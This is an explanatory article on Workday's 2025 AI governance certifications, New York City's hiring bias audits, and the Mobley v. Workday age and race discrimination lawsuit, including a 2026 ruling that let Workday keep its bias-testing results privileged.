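In 2025, Workday passed two outside assessments of how it manages its AI. They examined procedures and were not designed to measure whether a particular hiring tool rates one group lower than another. Workday runs tests for that itself. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* asked for the data and results, but a federal judge ruled in May 2026 that the company could keep them confidential.

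### The 2025 assessments

Workday (2025) announced two outside assessments on 12 June 2025. The audit firm Schellman certified the program against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The cybersecurity firm Coalfire evaluated Workday's processes against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

An ISO 42001 auditor examines a management system: whether the company has an AI policy, who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, and whether the company finds and corrects failures in its procedures. The NIST framework covers similar topics under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Coalfire, not NIST, judged that Workday is aligned with it.

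Suppose Workday's rules require a bias test before a hiring feature goes on sale. An auditor can ask for the record and check that someone ran the test, wrote down the result and decided what to do about it. If the impact ratio was 0.75 and a manager recorded a reason for releasing the feature anyway, the company may well have followed its procedure. Neither the standard nor the framework sets a minimum ratio. Workday said in a blog post that the assessments validated its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". That is reasonable if it means the assessors looked at how Workday organises the testing, but an employer can't learn from it what the tests found.

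The assessments are still useful, because an auditor who asks for records has a good chance of noticing when a company doesn't carry out its published principles. But Workday goes too far in the same post when it says the assessors "agree that Workday is a leader in responsible AI governance". A certificate shows that a company met a standard, which any number of its competitors can also meet.

Workday also helped to write some of the standards it cites, and following them is weaker evidence of good practice than satisfying a critic with no commercial interest. In its case study for NIST, Workday says it took part in every stage of the AI RMF's development. This is a minor concern, because the process was open and included academics, civil society groups and government bodies. Workday had a more direct role in a set of best practices for workplace AI, which it drew up with the Future of Privacy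 Forum, a US think tank. These apply NIST's four headings to tools used in important employment decisions. When Workday launched a new version in 2026, it argued that human oversight should vary with risk. That position may be right, but it also suits a company selling agents that work in the background.

### New York's bias audits

The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 come closer to what an applicant would want to know. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated tools in hiring to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, so a tool could pass and still rate people over 40 lower.

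*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement had been "ineffective" over the law's first two years. The responsible city agency had misrouted complaints and reviewed the published audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The March 2026 test of Spotlight has similar limits. It looked at gender and race among Workday's own applicants, so a good result would be weak evidence of how Spotlight grades nurses or warehouse workers at other employers, or older applicants at any employer.

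Federal agencies are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because an April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate impact a lower priority. Some states, however, are increasing oversight. Mills reports that Connecticut will require fuller disclosure about automated hiring tools from October 2027, including the kinds of data they use and how they were assessed.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says that employers with Workday's AI hiring tools turned down every one of his applications, of which there were more than 100, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Three more applicants are now named plaintiffs, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In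 Part Workday’s Motion*.

District Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claim go ahead. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a "collective" for the age claim, which allowed other applicants to opt in, and more than 15,000 have. Workday called that order procedural and based on "allegations, not evidence", according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. This is a fair description, because the judge was deciding who could join the case and made no finding that the tools were biased.

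ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that in June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software filters people out through proxies such as employment gaps, which can result from illness or disability. If Workday's documentation is accurate, the claim doesn't fit Candidate Skills Match well, because that tool ignores how recently someone acquired a skill and how many years they have worked. It might fit Spotlight better, since Spotlight grades whole résumés. Comparing many applicants' ratings would test this, and Workday had already done some testing of this kind.

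### The order of 29 May 2026

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant material from the other, a stage known as discovery. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday hand over the code, results and underlying data from its bias tests, along with several other things. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles such disputes in the case, ruled on all of them in one order:

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
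|---|---|---|
| Bias-testing data, code and results | Refused | Attorney-client privilege protects them |
| Customers' data on applicants | Refused | Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand |
| Workday's own equal-employment filings | Granted | Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so the filings bear on what it knew |
| Applicants' names and other identifying details | Moot | The plaintiffs had conceded elsewhere that they did not need names |

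Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential material it created to get legal advice. Workday supported its privilege claim with a declaration from one of its in-house lawyers. According to the declaration, lawyers had directed the tests so they could advise the company, and only people who needed the material for that purpose could see it.

The plaintiffs replied that privilege covers communications with lawyers, not facts. They argued that data scientists had written the code and that regulations had dictated what to test. They also argued that Workday had given up any privilege. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, lists their three grounds: that Workday had advertised its bias testing in an AI fact sheet, that it had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and that an external auditor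 had received the 2023 test data for Spotlight.

Beeler agreed that facts are not privileged, but thought this material was more than facts. A lawyer's choice of which applicants to include and which groups to compare may reveal what legal risk the lawyer is worried about. The material would not have been privileged just because lawyers ordered the tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she was persuaded because Workday's lawyers had "curated" the data, the overall purpose was legal advice and not business use, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

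She also rejected the argument about the fact sheet, finding that invoking the "mere existence" of bias testing outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh adds that Workday had not argued in the lawsuit itself that its tools were unbiased. If it had used favourable results to defend itself, it would have risked having to produce the data behind them.

The judge found that the tests had "probative value" but were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, as Favro points out in *AI Governance*. The plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to overrule her. On 24 June Lin left the order standing, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard is deferential, and the question could come up again later in the case.

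It is less clear which tools the privileged tests covered. Favro writes that lawyers directed the testing of Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, but the passage of the order that Houston Harbaugh quotes mentions only Candidate Skills Match. The difference matters most for Spotlight, a HiredScore tool, because HiredScore was still a separate company in 2023 and Workday's lawyers could hardly have directed its tests then.

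### A product safeguard or legal advice?

Workday has described the purpose of its bias testing differently in public and in court. In June 2026 a spokesperson told ITPro, "We rigorously test our products as part of our Responsible AI program", and said the purpose was to confirm that the tools do not harm protected groups. That sounds like quality control, which is a business purpose. In court, Workday said the overall purpose of its testing was legal advice.

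Both statements could be true if there are two sets of tests. The responsible-AI (RAI) team might run one set under its bias-testing protocol, while lawyers run another to estimate the company's legal exposure. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep the two separate. In that case, the first set should have produced results that the privilege does not obviously protect, and Workday could publish them without disclosing results from the second.

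The other possibility is that they are the same tests. Workday has not said publicly whether they are, and the other evidence is inconclusive. The plaintiffs assumed they were the same when making their argument about the fact sheet, and Beeler answered that argument without distinguishing the tests in the fact sheet from the ones in dispute. The RAI team is also part of the legal department, so a single test could easily serve both purposes.

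If they are the same, it is harder to see how the tests improve the product. Workday told the court that it restricted the data, code and results to people who needed them to give legal advice. An engineer trying to find out why a tool rates older applicants lower would normally want all three. The lawyers may tell engineers what to change without showing them the figures, but that is a roundabout way to fix software, and under the protocol, teams are supposed to record their findings and remedies.

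There is a decent argument for keeping such tests private, because a company that expects its opponents to read every result has a reason to test less or to avoid the comparisons most likely to embarrass it. Privilege lets its lawyers look for serious problems and advise accordingly. But outsiders then cannot tell whether a company looked hard and found little, or found a problem and left it alone. This may be a problem for employers too. Mills reports that Connecticut's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when it reviews a discrimination claim, so an employer there would want to show more than a vendor's assurance that testing took place.

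Workday was entitled to claim privilege over the tests, and the court agreed that it applied. But the company cannot reasonably ask the public to be reassured by those tests while withholding the results.

### Who has the applicants' data?

The plaintiffs would not need Workday's tests if they could run their own, but for that they would need each applicant's rating, race, sex, age and disability status. There are enough applications to test. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million through Workday Recruiting in 2024, though Workday's AI would have rated only some of them.

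Getting access to the data has been difficult. Under Workday's standard contract, the customer owns its data, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, and Beeler found that Workday therefore did not control it in the legal sense. The plaintiffs had to seek the data from the employers, but some of those they subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday instead, according to Maatman and colleagues. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve the problem themselves.

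The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame for how little they had by then. Lin wrote in January, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but not subpoenaed any of them. They had also asked for the bias tests in 2025 but never filed the further arguments that Beeler requested. Lin acknowledged that Workday was still producing documents and that some extension would probably be appropriate.

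Beeler did order Workday to produce two kinds of filings, but they are a modest substitute. The EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by job category, sex and race, but omits rejected applicants and age. The other kind goes to the office that monitors federal contractors and may include more about hiring. Both cover Workday's own workforce, so they cannot show how the tools performed for its customers.

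### Workday's defence

Workday says the plaintiffs' claims are false. Its spokesperson told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools consider only job qualifications. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. No court has found that the tools discriminate.

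In January 2026 Trindel went further, writing that there was "no evidence" that the tools harm protected groups. Hardly any outsider had been in a position to produce such evidence. The 2025 assessors had examined procedures, and the plaintiffs had not yet obtained the bias tests or subpoenaed a single employer. Individual employers could test how the tools treated their own applicants, but they had little reason to publish a bad result. So if Trindel meant that no outsider had produced evidence, her statement offered little reassurance. It would be much stronger if she meant that Workday's own tests had found no harm, but outsiders would need to see those tests to check it.

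### The fight over class certification

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The account by Columbus' BIN 1230 includes no selection rates or impact ratios to show how large the alleged differences are.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes. In one it opposed the proposed classes, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. In the other it asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its main arguments are:

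- Two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who opted in, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
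- The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and at nearly 500 that had not.

By those numbers, fewer than one in five of the employers had switched on a challenged tool, so a rejection through Workday's website is poor evidence of a rejection by its AI. The numbers don't show that the tools are harmless, though. Most applicants get a rejection or no reply wherever they apply, so a tool could lower older applicants' chances without any one of them noticing a difference.

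The criticism of the expert is serious for the plaintiffs, who have to prove their case and cannot prove age discrimination without data on age. But the lack of an age analysis is not evidence that the tools treat older applicants equally.

Workday's first argument is also strong, since a tool's effect can differ from one employer to the next. But if results vary too much with each employer's settings for a court to judge them together, then Workday's general tests cannot show that the tools harm nobody either.

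Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether applicants can sue as a group, not whether the tools are biased. If Workday wins, the people who opted in could still bring their own cases, but few of them could afford to analyse thousands of other applicants' ratings, and a disparate-impact claim is hard to prove without that analysis. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to get the data from the employers.
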